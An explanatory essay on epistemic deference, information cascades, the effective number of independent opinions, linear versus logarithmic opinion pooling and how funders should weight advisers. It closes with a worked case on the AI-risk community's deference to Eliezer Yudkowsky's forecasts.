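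A cascade starts sooner when the best-informed person goes first. Suppose everyone knows that Okello's evidence is right 71% of the time and each other person's is right 70%. If Okello decides first, everyone copies Okello, and the field is right 71% of the time. If Okello's evidence were right only 69% of the time, the second person would follow their own evidence. The third could then use three people's evidence and would be right 78% of the time. Real people don't know each other's accuracy this precisely, but the example is a good reason to ask a field's most respected strategist to speak last.

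Cascades are also easy to break, because they rest on little evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that, without public information, a group of 1,000 people whose individual evidence is right 75% of the time ends up in the correct cascade 81% of the time. This rises to 86% if an average of one public result arrives along the way, even if that result is no better than a single person's evidence, and to 98% with an average of ten. A field that works on thirty-year problems may wait a long time for even one such result.

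These models leave out conversation, so they overstate the risk of herding in most research. If people could see their predecessors' evidence, a long enough run of contrary evidence would change the group's view. Banerjee points out that herding needn't happen when people's choices vary finely enough to reveal what they know. A researcher who says "55%" tells colleagues more than one who only joins Okello's programme. The models fit best where newcomers mostly see which projects their seniors joined and which got funded.

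### The effective number of opinions

People can also make the same mistakes without copying each other, for instance because they trained on the same textbooks. To see what this does to a consensus, suppose n people estimate some quantity. Their errors average out to zero over many questions and have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation r. Squaring the group's average error gives n squared errors, each worth σ² on average, and n(n − 1) products of two different people's errors, each worth rσ². Dividing the total by n² gives the expected squared error of the average:

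(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

For m independent people, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Twenty people with a correlation of 0.5 count as 20/10.5, or about 1.9, independent people. The divisor is calculated the same way as in the earlier correction for linked questions. As the group grows, the number of independent people it counts as approaches 1 divided by the correlation, so at a correlation of 0.5 no group can count as more than two.

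| Correlation between errors | 5 people | 20 people | 100 people | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The result goes back to Clemen and Winkler (1985), who called the upper limits on information from dependent sources "remarkably low" in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, write that another correlated expert adds "usually very little".

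The assumption that everyone is equally accurate matters little. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, prove that the formula for the squared error still holds, averaged over all groups of a given size, when accuracy and correlation vary from person to person. Here r is the average product of two people's errors divided by the average squared error. They applied this to a survey of professional economic forecasters that has run in the United States since 1968. Depending on how far ahead people were forecasting, r was between 0.80 and 0.84 for economic growth and between 0.58 and 0.65 for inflation. When the survey's roughly forty current participants forecast the next quarter, they count as about 1.2 independent people on growth and 1.7 on inflation. Averaging five to ten of their forecasts gives nearly all the benefit of averaging all forty.

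Economists can have a high r without copying each other. When a pandemic shuts down the economy, forecasters who have never met will all be wrong in the same direction. The effective number measures how much averaging improves accuracy, whatever the reason for the shared errors.

### Estimating the correlation

If a group has enough resolved forecasts, an assessor can find the effective number without first calculating r, by dividing the members' average squared error by the squared error of their averaged forecast. For example, if twenty advisers have an average Brier score of 0.20 and their averaged forecast scores 0.12, they count as 0.20/0.12, or about 1.7 people. The formula then gives r = 0.58.

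A field with few resolved forecasts can use calibration questions to estimate how correlated its researchers' errors are. This estimate will probably be too low for questions of strategy. Researchers can look up separate measurements of how long drug trials take, but they may all have the same essay in mind when they think about the next thirty years.

The assessor can also ask people to estimate the correlation. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared ways of getting people to judge how strongly variables are related. Direct estimates of the correlation varied less than estimates derived from other kinds of question, and averaging the answers from several methods could improve the estimates. An estimate for a research field is unlikely to be precise, but even a rough one is useful, because twenty people's opinions are equivalent to about seven independent opinions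 if the correlation is 0.1 and about two if it is 0.5.

### What is good for a member and what is good for the field

Hana made the right choice for herself. After seeing two people move, she would be right 75% of the time by following them and 70% by going with her own evidence. But if the first five people had all gone with their own evidence, everyone after them could have followed the majority of the five and been right 84% of the time. The third, fourth and fifth people would each have lost four or five percentage points of accuracy, and everyone later in the line would have gained eight or nine.

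Banerjee shows that a large group can do better if its early members can't see each other's choices. A funder could arrange this by collecting the first ten or twenty opinions privately before publishing any.

Hana could also resolve most of the conflict herself by telling her colleagues her independent impression and then acting on her adjusted view. That would give them her evidence while still letting her benefit from theirs.

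That doesn't work for choosing what to study, because an approach that nobody tries produces no evidence. Suppose ten researchers can work on two approaches, with independent chances of success of 60% and 30%, and five people are enough to find out whether either one works. If all ten choose the better approach, the field has a 60% chance of success. If they split evenly, it has a 72% chance, but five people must spend years on something they expect to fail, which gives each of them an understandable reason to prefer the other approach.

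Choosing whom to consult involves a similar conflict, between accuracy and independence. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* models forecasters of different types, where people of the same type tend to make similar errors. It finds that the most accurate type should be the majority in a small group, but that the type whose members' errors are least alike should be the majority in a large one. Suppose one school of thought has an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 between members' errors, while its rivals have a variance of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.2. A funder choosing one adviser should pick from the first school. But averaging twenty people's forecasts gives an expected squared error of 0.81 for the first school and 0.36 for its rivals.

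### Should researchers talk to each other less?

Zollman (2007) used computer simulations in *The communication structure of epistemic communities* and found that, in some contexts, scientists as a group were more reliable when they knew less about each other's results. The more reliable groups also took longer to reach the right answer.

The model is like a group of doctors choosing between a familiar treatment and a new one that is slightly better. The doctors know how often the familiar treatment works, so they learn only from patients who get the new one. Each doctor uses whichever treatment seems better, shares the results with certain colleagues, and adjusts their opinion in light of their colleagues' results. If the first results for the new treatment are unlucky and everyone hears about them, all the doctors may abandon it, and then nobody will discover the mistake. If the results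 spread slowly, some doctors will keep using the new treatment long enough to find out that it is better.

Later researchers have found that this happens only under fairly narrow conditions. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2015) shows that the benefit of fewer connections fades as the problem gets easier, either because the new treatment is much better or because each doctor treats more patients. With ten doctors who each run 1,000 trials per round, the benefit disappears once the new treatment is more than about 2.5 percentage points better. In the simulations from *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022), groups very occasionally agreed on the wrong answer, but only when everyone was connected to everyone else and the problem was hard.

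Limiting what people learn from each other has drawbacks too. In *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023), simulated researchers who discounted their neighbours' evidence took longer to reach the truth. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) models researchers who also want to act like their colleagues. Much of a community can then hold accurate beliefs but act against them. In a survey of the subject, Zollman (2025) concludes that the shape of a network has no simple relationship to what its members come to believe.

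Strategic questions are hard and have little evidence on either side, so Zollman's effect may well apply to them. Nobody has measured whether it does, and I wouldn't advise a field to hide its results because of these simulations. The benefit comes from some people continuing to test the unpopular option, and a funder can pay for that directly. Sharing evidence also corrects a cascade like Hana's, where people could see each other's choices but not their reasons.

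### A correlated failure in AI safety

Benson-Tilsen thinks something like a cascade happened among people working on AI risk, and that he took part in it by following Yudkowsky into decision theory. When people asked him around 2016 why he was working on decision theory, he said it might reveal what kinds of agents are possible, and so how to set an AI's values. In *The problem of graceful deference*, he says he wishes he had just said that Yudkowsky had influenced him, that the subject interested him and that he knew some maths. The longer explanation was also true, and he could have added it afterwards. But anyone who heard only that explanation would have counted him as a second person who had independently concluded that decision theory was important.

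He suspects that, partly through Yudkowsky's early influence, the group put too much into technical research and too little into persuading everyone not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. He calls this "a distributed correlated failure, caused by deference". No one person had to make a large mistake, because each person's small one pointed the same way. (Whether Yudkowsky was the right person to follow is a separate dispute.)

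Benson-Tilsen made a similar complaint about the belief that AGI will arrive within ten years, which guided most spending on AI risk in 2025. He thought the consensus was somewhat overconfident and less of a consensus than it seemed. If people said they believed it mainly because two particular thinkers did, he could criticise those thinkers' arguments instead of "an amorphous unaccountable ooze".

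This is one participant's tentative account. A group of independent thinkers with technical backgrounds might have favoured technical research anyway. To tell the difference, somebody would have had to ask them at the time where their views came from.

### Deferring without misleading others

Benson-Tilsen doesn't expect people to stop deferring. *Tools for deferring gracefully* lists ways for them to defer with less damage, though he admits he uses these methods only a bit.

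Saying when you are deferring, and to whom, helps listeners avoid double counting and trace errors. If someone who says a drug is dangerous also names the study they are relying on, a colleague may know that its analysis was wrong. Doing this takes effort, because people forget where they got their beliefs, and it can hurt their pride, because most people would rather sound as if they had worked things out themselves. If you can't easily recall the arguments for a belief or say what would change your mind, you may be deferring without realizing it.

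Reporting the unadjusted view separately can greatly change a listener's estimate. Suppose two researchers both start by giving a method a 10% chance of working, and both now say 40%. If one copied the other, a listener who also started at 10% should say 40%. But if each reached 40% from separate evidence, each body of evidence multiplied the odds by six, and together they justify 80%. Without the unadjusted views, the listener can't tell which estimate is right. However, people must then keep track of two numbers, and the unadjusted one may be little more than a guess if they have hardly studied the question. Saying how much work went into it helps.

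When a critic challenges a belief you hold on trust, Benson-Tilsen recommends referring them to the person you got it from, which he calls "Take me to your leader". This spares you from inventing reasons you never relied on and lets the critic argue with someone who knows the subject. You should still say what would make you stop trusting that person, such as visible mistakes in their main argument. Referring critics puts a lot of work on the source, who may never have asked for followers. It can also protect bad advice, because two hundred followers can all decline to defend it while Okello is too busy to reply. This seems fair only if followers reduce their confidence when the source leaves a serious objection unanswered for long enough.

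Finally, he suggests treating the people you defer to as stewards of your judgement, whom you can dismiss, and keeping a public account of how they used your trust. In 2026, a funder might publish a note explaining why it defers to Okello on new drugs and which results by 2029 would make it reconsider. Without such a note, trust can continue out of habit, or because so many others trust the same person. *Dangers of deference* warns that choosing leaders by how many followers they already have makes all the other problems worse. The drawbacks of keeping a public account are some bookkeeping and the risk that advisers will become timid if they know someone is recording their mistakes.

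These habits are harder to adopt alone. Someone Benson-Tilsen had mentored replied that people can keep deferring even when they know they are doing it and dislike it, because their colleagues and funders reward it. People who openly disagree, unlike those who agree, have to defend their whole argument from scratch to anyone who asks. Admitting to deference corrects the count of opinions, but everyone still works on the same thing, so a field that wants people to explore other options has to pay them to do so.

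### Tracing where a field's views come from

In the 1940s, two researchers asked Iowa farmers why they had started planting hybrid corn, and the most common reason was that a neighbour had, as Bikhchandani and colleagues recount. A research field could ask its members something similar about one important claim, such as Okello's forecast of drug resistance. Five questions would be enough:

1. What probability do you give this claim?
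2. What probability would you give it on your own evidence alone?
3. Divide 100 points between your own investigation and the people or writings that most influenced your answer.
4. About how many hours have you spent checking the claim yourself?
5. If the person you gave the most points to publicly changed their mind tomorrow, what would your answer to the first question become?

Suppose twenty people reply. Okello and eleven others trace their views entirely to Okello's investigation. A rival and three others trace theirs to the rival's, and the remaining four each did their own work. Some links will be indirect, so if Gus names Hana and Hana names Okello, Gus belongs in Okello's group. Write w for each source's share of the total influence, which here is 0.6, 0.2 and four lots of 0.05. If the sources are independent and equally accurate, the effective number of opinions in a plain average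 is

1 / Σw² = 1 / (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01) ≈ 2.4

The same formula works when people split their points, as long as the assessor follows each share back to the investigation it came from. Averaging the six sources equally, instead of the twenty people, would raise the effective number to six. (These figures are probably too high, because the six investigators may have relied on the same data.)

People will misremember their influences and may exaggerate their independence, which is why the survey includes the fifth question. If somebody claims to have done 90% of the work themselves but their confidence would drop from 80% to 30% if Okello changed sides, the second answer is probably more accurate. An outsider should collect the replies, since tracing the links requires names and few junior researchers will want Okello to read theirs. The survey should go out before a big conference, while people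 still remember what they thought on their own.

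## Setting the weight and acting on it

After working out who copied whose opinion, a funder still has to turn the remaining opinions into a decision. Suppose Okello gives a 90% chance that resistance will make today's malaria drugs ineffective by 2036, and the rest of the field, counted as one opinion, gives 10%. The funder gives Okello a weight of 0.2 and the rest of the field 0.8.

### Two ways to combine probabilities

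Linear pooling takes the weighted average of the probabilities:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

Logarithmic pooling averages the log-odds instead. The odds are p/(1 − p), so 90% is 9 to 1 and 10% is 1 to 9, and

0.2 × ln 9 + 0.8 × ln(1/9) ≈ −1.32

This converts back to odds of about 0.27 to 1, or a probability of about 21%.

A funder who would act the same way at 21% and 26% doesn't need to choose between the rules. The rules' results differ much more when somebody is nearly certain.

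| Okello | Everyone else | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 26% | 21% |
| 99.9% | 10% | 28% | 41% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 18% | 0.6% |

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) treats logarithmic pooling's sensitivity to low probabilities as an advantage, and reports that it typically does better than linear pooling on real data. But the same sensitivity is dangerous when a strategist is overconfident. If one person assigns a claim a probability of 100% and nobody else assigns it 0%, the logarithmic pool is 100%, however small that person's weight.

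Linear pooling is exactly right when one source is correct and nobody knows which, as Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) explain in *Every pooling rule has its world*. The weight of 0.2 is then the probability that Okello's picture is correct. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who give 10% and 1%, and a listener who can't tell which to trust. The linear pool is 5.5% and the logarithmic pool is 3.2%. If the 10% has an even chance of being right, it contributes 5 percentage points by itself, so 3.2% is too low.

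Roussos cautiously recommends linear pooling for policymakers, partly because the squared error of an average is never larger than the average of the individual squared errors. Someone who can't tell which experts are more accurate will therefore do at least as well, on average, by using the mean as by picking an expert at random. Roussos also cites a review of 30 comparisons in which equally weighted averages reduced errors by 12.5% compared with a typical single forecast.

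The rules also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose a laboratory result is 80% likely if resistance is going to spread and 40% likely if it isn't, so it doubles everyone's odds. The logarithmic pool becomes 35% whether the funder pools before or after people hear the result. With linear pooling and fixed weights, the answer is 41% if the funder pools first and 33% if people update first. Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, reply that the weights shouldn't stay fixed. They describe a rule from the statistician Howard Raiffa, under which an adviser's new weight is proportional to

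old weight × the probability the adviser gave to what happened

Okello gave the laboratory result a 76% chance, against the others' 44%, so Okello's weight rises from 0.20 to 0.30, and both orders now give 41%. Roussos thinks the order rarely matters for policy, because a policymaker who learns something new will usually ask the experts again.

(Logarithmic pooling has an odd feature when there are more than two outcomes. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, two forecasters both give a 50% chance of no rain but disagree about whether any rain will be heavy or light. Pooling all three outcomes puts the chance of no rain at 52%, which neither of them believes.)

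For a funder weighing one strategist against a field, linear pooling is usually the better starting point, because the main uncertainty is whose view is right. If the decision depends on a very small probability, it's worth pooling the estimates both ways and finding out why the results differ.

### The case for modesty

The calculation so far leaves out what the funder thinks. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that you should nearly always give your own conviction no more weight than that of one other equally capable person.

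Lewis's main argument is about symmetry. Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees. After telling each other all their reasons, Adam is 80% confident that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% confident. An outsider who knows only this should say 60%, and over ten thousand such trees would do better by splitting the difference than by always leaning towards the same person. Adam has no better reason than the outsider to favour his own estimate. If he moves back towards 80% because the leaf shape still strikes him as decisive, he counts the leaf shape twice, since it already went into his 80%.

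Lewis thinks you should move further towards others' views when they know more than you. For example, a person with a sundial who can see an atomic clock gains nothing by averaging the two times.

Lewis concedes that splitting the difference is only an approximation. Suppose two people each see one of two coins, and both coins show heads. Each reports a 50% chance that both are heads, so the average is 50%. But the two reports together imply 100%, because anyone who had seen tails would have reported zero. When people hold different pieces of evidence, they do better to share them than to pool their conclusions.

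When people say a field's experts are biased or have a poor record, Lewis asks, "How are you better?" An economist's politics may distort their judgement, but an amateur has politics too and usually knows less economics. Lewis thinks even the best contrarians are like venture capitalists, whose bold guesses come true more often than chance would predict but less than half the time.

Modesty is harder to apply when it isn't clear who the experts are. In the early 1940s, experts on explosives would probably have denied that a vastly more powerful bomb was coming, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said it was. A young field may have no established experts on its strategy. Lewis, who was working on catastrophic biological risks when he wrote, calls the subject understudied and worries about its founders having too much influence. In such cases, he suggests imagining many equally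 reasonable people studying the question and asking whether they would agree with you.

Widespread modesty can also slow a group down. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* simulated people guessing a cow's weight in turn, where each announces

D × (average guess so far) + (1 − D) × (own observation)

The more people deferred, the more slowly their average guess approached the true weight. By this formula, the average of a hundred announced guesses is about as accurate as 42 independent observations when D is 50%, and about as accurate as five when D is 80%. Lewis's remedy, described earlier, is for people to announce their independent impressions and act on their adjusted views.

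### Combining advice instead of beliefs

Lewis's approach gives a funder a probability, but a plan depends on many probabilities and on what the funder wants. In *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, Richard Ngo (2022) argues that pooling beliefs before planning can go badly wrong. A worldview here is a connected set of beliefs and priorities that yields its own advice, such as an ideology, a scientific school or one person's outlook.

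Ngo's example is an application to MIT. One worldview expects you to get in and regret going, while the other expects you to be rejected but thinks you would love it. To put numbers on it:

| | Chance of admission | Chance of being glad, if admitted | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First worldview | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Second worldview | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Average of each column | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
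| Averaging first, then multiplying | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

If applying is worth the trouble only when the chance of a happy outcome is above 15%, it isn't worth it under either worldview, but someone who averages first will still apply.

The multiplication is wrong because admission affects the chance of being glad under the average of the two worldviews, though not under either one alone. Elkin and Pettigrew explain that linear pooling almost never preserves this kind of independence, even when everybody agrees on it. An acceptance letter would be evidence for the first worldview, raising its weight from 0.5 to 0.9 under Raiffa's rule. The chance of being glad would then be 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the chance of being both admitted and glad is 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09, as before.

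So someone pooling views carefully can avoid the trap by averaging only the final answers. Ngo accepts this but thinks people seldom do it. He adds that final answers often can't be compared, because worldviews that value different things don't share a unit. One worldview might measure success in lives saved and another in knowledge gained, and multiplying either scale by a thousand would change the average without changing what that worldview recommends. A worldview with an astronomically large estimate of some benefit could also determine every decision, even with a tiny weight.

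Ngo's alternative is to derive advice from each worldview separately and then combine it. He describes a parliament in which each worldview has a delegate, who gets votes in proportion to the worldview's weight and uses them on the decisions that matter most to it. In the MIT case, both delegates would vote against making much effort. If they disagree about spending, each can have a share of the budget. Splitting the budget works well when the first dollars do the most good. For instance, if a programme's benefit grew with the square root of its budget, half the money would buy 71% of the benefit.

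### Being right about something new

Ngo's approach weights advisers by how useful their advice is, not by how accurate their probabilities are. Someone whose worldview is "don't believe extreme claims" will nearly always be right, but may miss the few opportunities that matter most. Ngo therefore gives much more credit for predictions that were novel and correct in direction than for exact calibration.

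Suppose an adviser named Tomas picks five research projects that everyone else gives a 10% chance of success. He gives each one 80%, and two succeed. His average Brier score is 0.40, which is worse than everyone else's 0.33. But if each project costs $1 million and a success is worth $5 million, a funder who followed him would have spent $5 million and got successes worth $10 million, while the others would have advised funding none of the projects.

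Tomas's overconfidence need not change which project he ranks first, but it matters when a decision depends on how likely success is. If a success were worth only $2 million, his 80% estimate would justify funding every project, but funding them all would lose money because only 40% succeeded. Five projects are also a very small sample. Even if each had only a 10% chance, two or more would succeed about 8% of the time.

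### Objections to Ngo's approach

Advice is harder to score than predictions, as Ngo concedes. If someone advises you on a dozen possible careers, you can test only their advice about the one you choose, whereas a dozen predictions can all be checked. In practice people will mostly have to judge advice by the adviser's forecasts, and Ngo thinks this is fine if they remember that the forecasts are a stand-in for the quality of the advice.

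Ngo also has no formal method for finding a fair compromise in the parliament, and admits that delegates could bargain well only if they understood one another, which the approach was meant to make unnecessary. Delegates might also make threats, and one that barely cared about anything could still put all its votes behind a trivial preference. Ngo answers that people have good intuitions about fair compromise and that real decisions usually offer more than two options. That seems reasonable for dividing a grant budget, but less so for Ade, whose only options are to build a barrier on the Thames or not.

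A more basic objection is that a funder rarely needs to weigh whole worldviews against each other. Most people make strong claims about a few things and say little about the rest. Okello knows about parasites and an economist knows about donors, so a funder can take the biology from one and the economics from the other. Where they conflict, the funder can identify the assumption that causes the conflict and look for evidence about it. Giving each worldview a block of votes would discard the information about who knows what and why they disagree.

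Ngo's approach is meant for people who lack the time or knowledge to merge worldviews piece by piece, and for worldviews so broad that they clash nearly everywhere. A sensible order is to first merge whatever can be merged piece by piece, then pool probabilities on the factual questions that remain open, and finally divide the budget between worldviews where they still disagree, especially about values.

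### A procedure

**The funder should correct known overconfidence first.** If an adviser exaggerates log-odds by a factor of k, Tammet and colleagues show that dividing them by k corrects them exactly. Tetlock's experts were right about 70% of the time when they said 90%, which implies a k of about 2.6. That k also turns 99% into 85% and 60% into 54%. If Okello's record shows a similar pattern, the 90% forecast becomes 70%, and the linear pool falls from 26% to 22%. The funder shouldn't also cut Okello's weight for the same overconfidence. The factor has to come from the adviser's own record, since the Canadian intelligence analysts needed the opposite correction.

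This correction pulls forecasts towards 50%, which is wrong for rare events. Tomas's 80% forecasts should move towards the 10% that everyone else expected. Halving the distance in log-odds brings them to 40%, the share that succeeded. (This is the same as a logarithmic pool of Tomas and the others with equal weights.)

**Set separate weights for different types of question.** Elkin and Pettigrew describe three epidemiologists who give 20%, 60% and 70% chances that polio will be gone by 2030. The equally weighted average is 50%, but it falls to 46% if the third, who doesn't work directly on polio, gets half the weight of each of the others. For Okello, a funder might choose these weights:

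| Question | Okello's weight | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How long will a new drug take? | 0.5 | Okello has watched many drugs go through trials |
| How far will resistance spread? | 0.2 | Several other specialists know as much |
| How will donors respond? | 0.05 | Okello knows little more than other informed people |
| How much do future patients matter? | None | The funder has to answer this |

Weighting experts differently on different questions can produce impossible answers if the questions overlap. Suppose a biologist gives a new drug a 30% chance of working and a 20% chance of both working and having donors pay for it. An economist says 90% and 80%. If the biologist has a weight of 0.8 on the first question and the economist has 0.8 on the second, the weighted answers are 42% and 68%, but the drug can't be more likely to work and have donors pay for it than to work at all. The funder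 can avoid this by making the second question the chance that donors pay if the drug works. The weighted answer to that is 84%, and multiplying it by 42% gives a 35% chance of both.

Giving every panel member equal weight still requires these judgements because, as Roussos points out, whoever chose the panel has already given everyone else a weight of zero. Choosing the scoring rule also involves a value judgement, since for a flood barrier a missed flood may matter far more than a false alarm. Roussos thinks policymakers should help choose the rule.

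**Investigate personally when the answer could change the decision and is worth more than it costs.** Suppose moving an extra $1 million to new drugs would do $3 million more good than leaving it where it is if resistance spreads, and $1 million less good if it doesn't. At 22%, the expected result is a loss of $120,000, so the funder should leave the money alone. Now suppose an investigation would give the right answer 80% of the time in either case, and the funder would move the money only if it pointed to resistance. The expected gain is

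0.22 × 0.8 × $3 million − 0.78 × 0.2 × $1 million = $372,000

The investigation is worth paying for if it costs less than that. Lewis suggests a cheaper test for a disputed argument. A supporter and a sceptic hire a neutral expert to read the argument. If the expert is largely persuaded, the sceptic pays the fee; otherwise the supporter does.

A field should reserve a share of its funding for approaches that its main advisers reject, in case it has given those advisers the wrong weight. The share has to be large enough to give at least one such approach a proper trial, so a small funder may do better to back one dissenting project at a time than to give a little to five.

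**The funder should write down what would change the weight and when the review will happen.** It can put both in the public note described earlier, which explains why it defers to Okello. For large decisions that are hard to reverse, Lewis suggests waiting a while after the evidence favours a change, in case it swings back.

### One budget

Suppose the funder has $10 million a year for malaria drugs. Most of the field would put 10% of it into new types of drug, and Okello would put in 50%. After considering the weights above, the funder gives Okello's overall advice a weight of 0.25. It sets aside $1 million for dissenting approaches and $200,000 to investigate the resistance forecast, which leaves $8.8 million. The share for new types of drug is then

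0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%

| Use | Amount |
|---|---|
| Improving today's drugs | $7.04 million |
| New types of drug | $1.76 million |
| Dissenting approaches | $1.00 million |
| Investigating the resistance forecast | $0.20 million |

A useful check is to leave out one adviser at a time and recalculate. Without Okello, new types would get $880,000, so half their money depends on one person's judgement.

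For the 2028 review, the funder chooses to check whether resistance has appeared in a particular country that has none today. Okello gives this a 60% chance and the others give it 20%. If it happens, Raiffa's rule raises Okello's weight from 0.25 to 0.5, and new types get $2.64 million. If it doesn't, the weight falls to 0.14 and new types get $1.38 million. These are large changes for a single result, and the rule assumes one of the two views is right, so a cautious funder might adjust the weight only part of the way.

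### The same advice in three roles

A newcomer choosing a first research topic can't divide a career the way a funder divides a budget. Someone who can't yet judge the strategy should mostly accept the field's view of it, and prefer work that would be useful whether or not Okello is right. Studying how parasites become resistant, for example, could help with both old drugs and new ones. A newcomer can still spend a month checking one important claim. A month is less than 2% of a five-year project, so the check is worthwhile if it is expected to improve the choice of project by more than that.

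A senior researcher has more evidence of their own and more reason to act on it. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who thinks researchers should reach their own conclusions about economic models because that is how a profession finds its mistakes. But he thinks a researcher who was made dictator should carry out the consensus policy. Suppose a senior malaria researcher puts the chance of widespread resistance at 60% based on their own evidence, and at 30% after considering everyone else's. They can reasonably spend years on new drugs because of the 60%, but they should base their advice to a health minister on the 30% and explain the difference.

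A funder is more like Sumner's dictator, since its choices determine what many other people work on. It should therefore stay closer to the pooled view than a researcher needs to, and it has less excuse for skipping the investigation. It can also support several approaches at once, including some it expects to fail. It should say publicly which grants come from the dissenting share, or applicants may take them as a sign that it has changed its mind.

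## A worked case: the dispute over deferring to Eliezer Yudkowsky on AI risk

People who work on the risks of advanced AI have argued in public about how far to defer to one strategist, Eliezer Yudkowsky, so their field is a good place to try these methods. Yudkowsky has written about AI since the 1990s and helped found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did more than anyone else to develop and popularise the worry that an AI with the wrong goals could kill everyone. His April 2022 essay "Death with Dignity" treated that outcome as almost certain.

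Newcomers had ordinary reasons to defer to Yudkowsky. He had probably spent more time on AI risk than anyone else alive, and many of them admired his essays on how to reason. One reader said he would probably have skipped a post titled "AGI Ruin" by a stranger, but he read it carefully because of Yudkowsky's record and writing.

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that people were giving Yudkowsky's probabilities too much weight. As evidence of deference, he pointed out that "Death with Dignity" had a large effect on readers although it contained no substantial new arguments. A defender replied that Yudkowsky had published hundreds of thousands of words of argument a few months earlier, but another reader doubted that many people had read them. Garfinkel still recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments, and claimed only that people shouldn't defer to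 him more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time.

### The predictions on Garfinkel's list

Yudkowsky's two clearest failed predictions are old. In an essay he last revised in 1999, aged about 20, he guessed that world-transforming nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". He was virtually certain that people would misuse it, and hoped somebody would build a superintelligent AI first. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". The team didn't build one, and Garfinkel knew of no later work that had built on its designs, though he admitted he hadn't properly read the main papers.

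The nanotechnology essay predicted when nanotechnology would arrive and claimed that it would probably destroy us. The date was wrong. The second claim was conditional on nanotechnology arriving, so an assessor should mark it void, like the Joint Chiefs' forecast for the Trinidad landing, which never took place.

Garfinkel's other examples are harder to judge. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined "a brain in a box in a basement", an AI written by a small team with a few deep insights and little computing power. The AI would improve itself and very quickly overtake the rest of the world. Hanson thought computing power and data would matter more. Garfinkel thought the next decade fit Hanson's view better, because AI progress had used enormous amounts of both.

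Other readers disagreed. Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI, thought the decade fit Yudkowsky's picture better, because a few dozen lines of general-purpose code, run on far more computing power, had replaced many specialised systems. Hanson had also praised Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by entering facts by hand, which now looks like a dead end. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thought Hanson had done better on whether progress would be gradual and spread across many groups, but worse on dates.

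The two sides were partly arguing about different claims. The prediction that AI won't take much computing power has done badly so far, while the prediction that one team will suddenly pull ahead is still open. A MIRI employee who defended Yudkowsky on most points conceded that he had failed to predict the success of deep learning, the method behind modern AI, and deserved less credit than some people who had predicted it.

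Garfinkel also complained that Yudkowsky's early arguments were too incomplete to justify the roughly 50% chance of catastrophe he remembers assigning in the early 2010s. Those arguments usually assumed that AI would go from human level to far beyond it very fast. A critic answered that the danger is much the same whether this takes a week or a few years. We can't settle who was right by seeing what happens, because 50% could have been unreasonable on the evidence available in 2012 even if the catastrophe occurs. An assessor therefore has to read the arguments or leave this complaint out.

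### What a selected list is worth

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said that a fuller review would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He also thought there was about a 50% chance that he would want to correct something.

Misses are much weaker evidence against a forecaster when a critic has searched for them. Suppose somebody has made 20 independent predictions of things that would "probably" happen. If 70% of such predictions come true, a critic who searches all 20 has a 99% chance of finding at least two misses. If only 30% come true, the chance is almost 100%. Finding two misses therefore barely helps to distinguish the two kinds of forecaster. But if a fixed rule had selected just two predictions and both had failed, the odds would shift towards the less accurate kind by a factor of (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4. The factor would be only about 2.3 if both had failed because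 of the same mistake.

Garfinkel's list falls between these cases. He explained afterwards that he had meant to list the dramatic beliefs about technology that guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career, which would have been a rule of sorts. He then realised he couldn't be sure his examples were the main ones, so he dropped that claim and kept the examples that had come to mind. Another reader pointed out that both clear misses came from the same early stage, so they may well share a cause, such as too much optimism about how fast technology moves.

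In the same follow-up, Garfinkel said his main conclusion was "importantly under-supported" by the post. In a second version, he would either defend it properly or offer the examples only as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. He would also qualify or remove one example because readers had suggested a better interpretation. That example concerned a theorem about consistent choices, which Yudkowsky had used to argue that advanced AI would be dangerous. Garfinkel still thought that Yudkowsky's record suggests a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions, and that people should discuss such records openly.

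### The replies

One reader compared using the nanotechnology prediction to digging up a high-school essay. The reader said that at that age he had believed any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode within a year. Garfinkel answered that most teenagers don't found an organisation on such a belief and spend years on it. He also thought the old prediction was strikingly similar to the current one, since in both a new technology will almost certainly kill everyone soon.

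Yudkowsky came to see misaligned AI as a grave danger only a few years after the nanotechnology essay, so if his youth is a reason to give his early mistakes less weight, it is also a reason to give that insight less weight.

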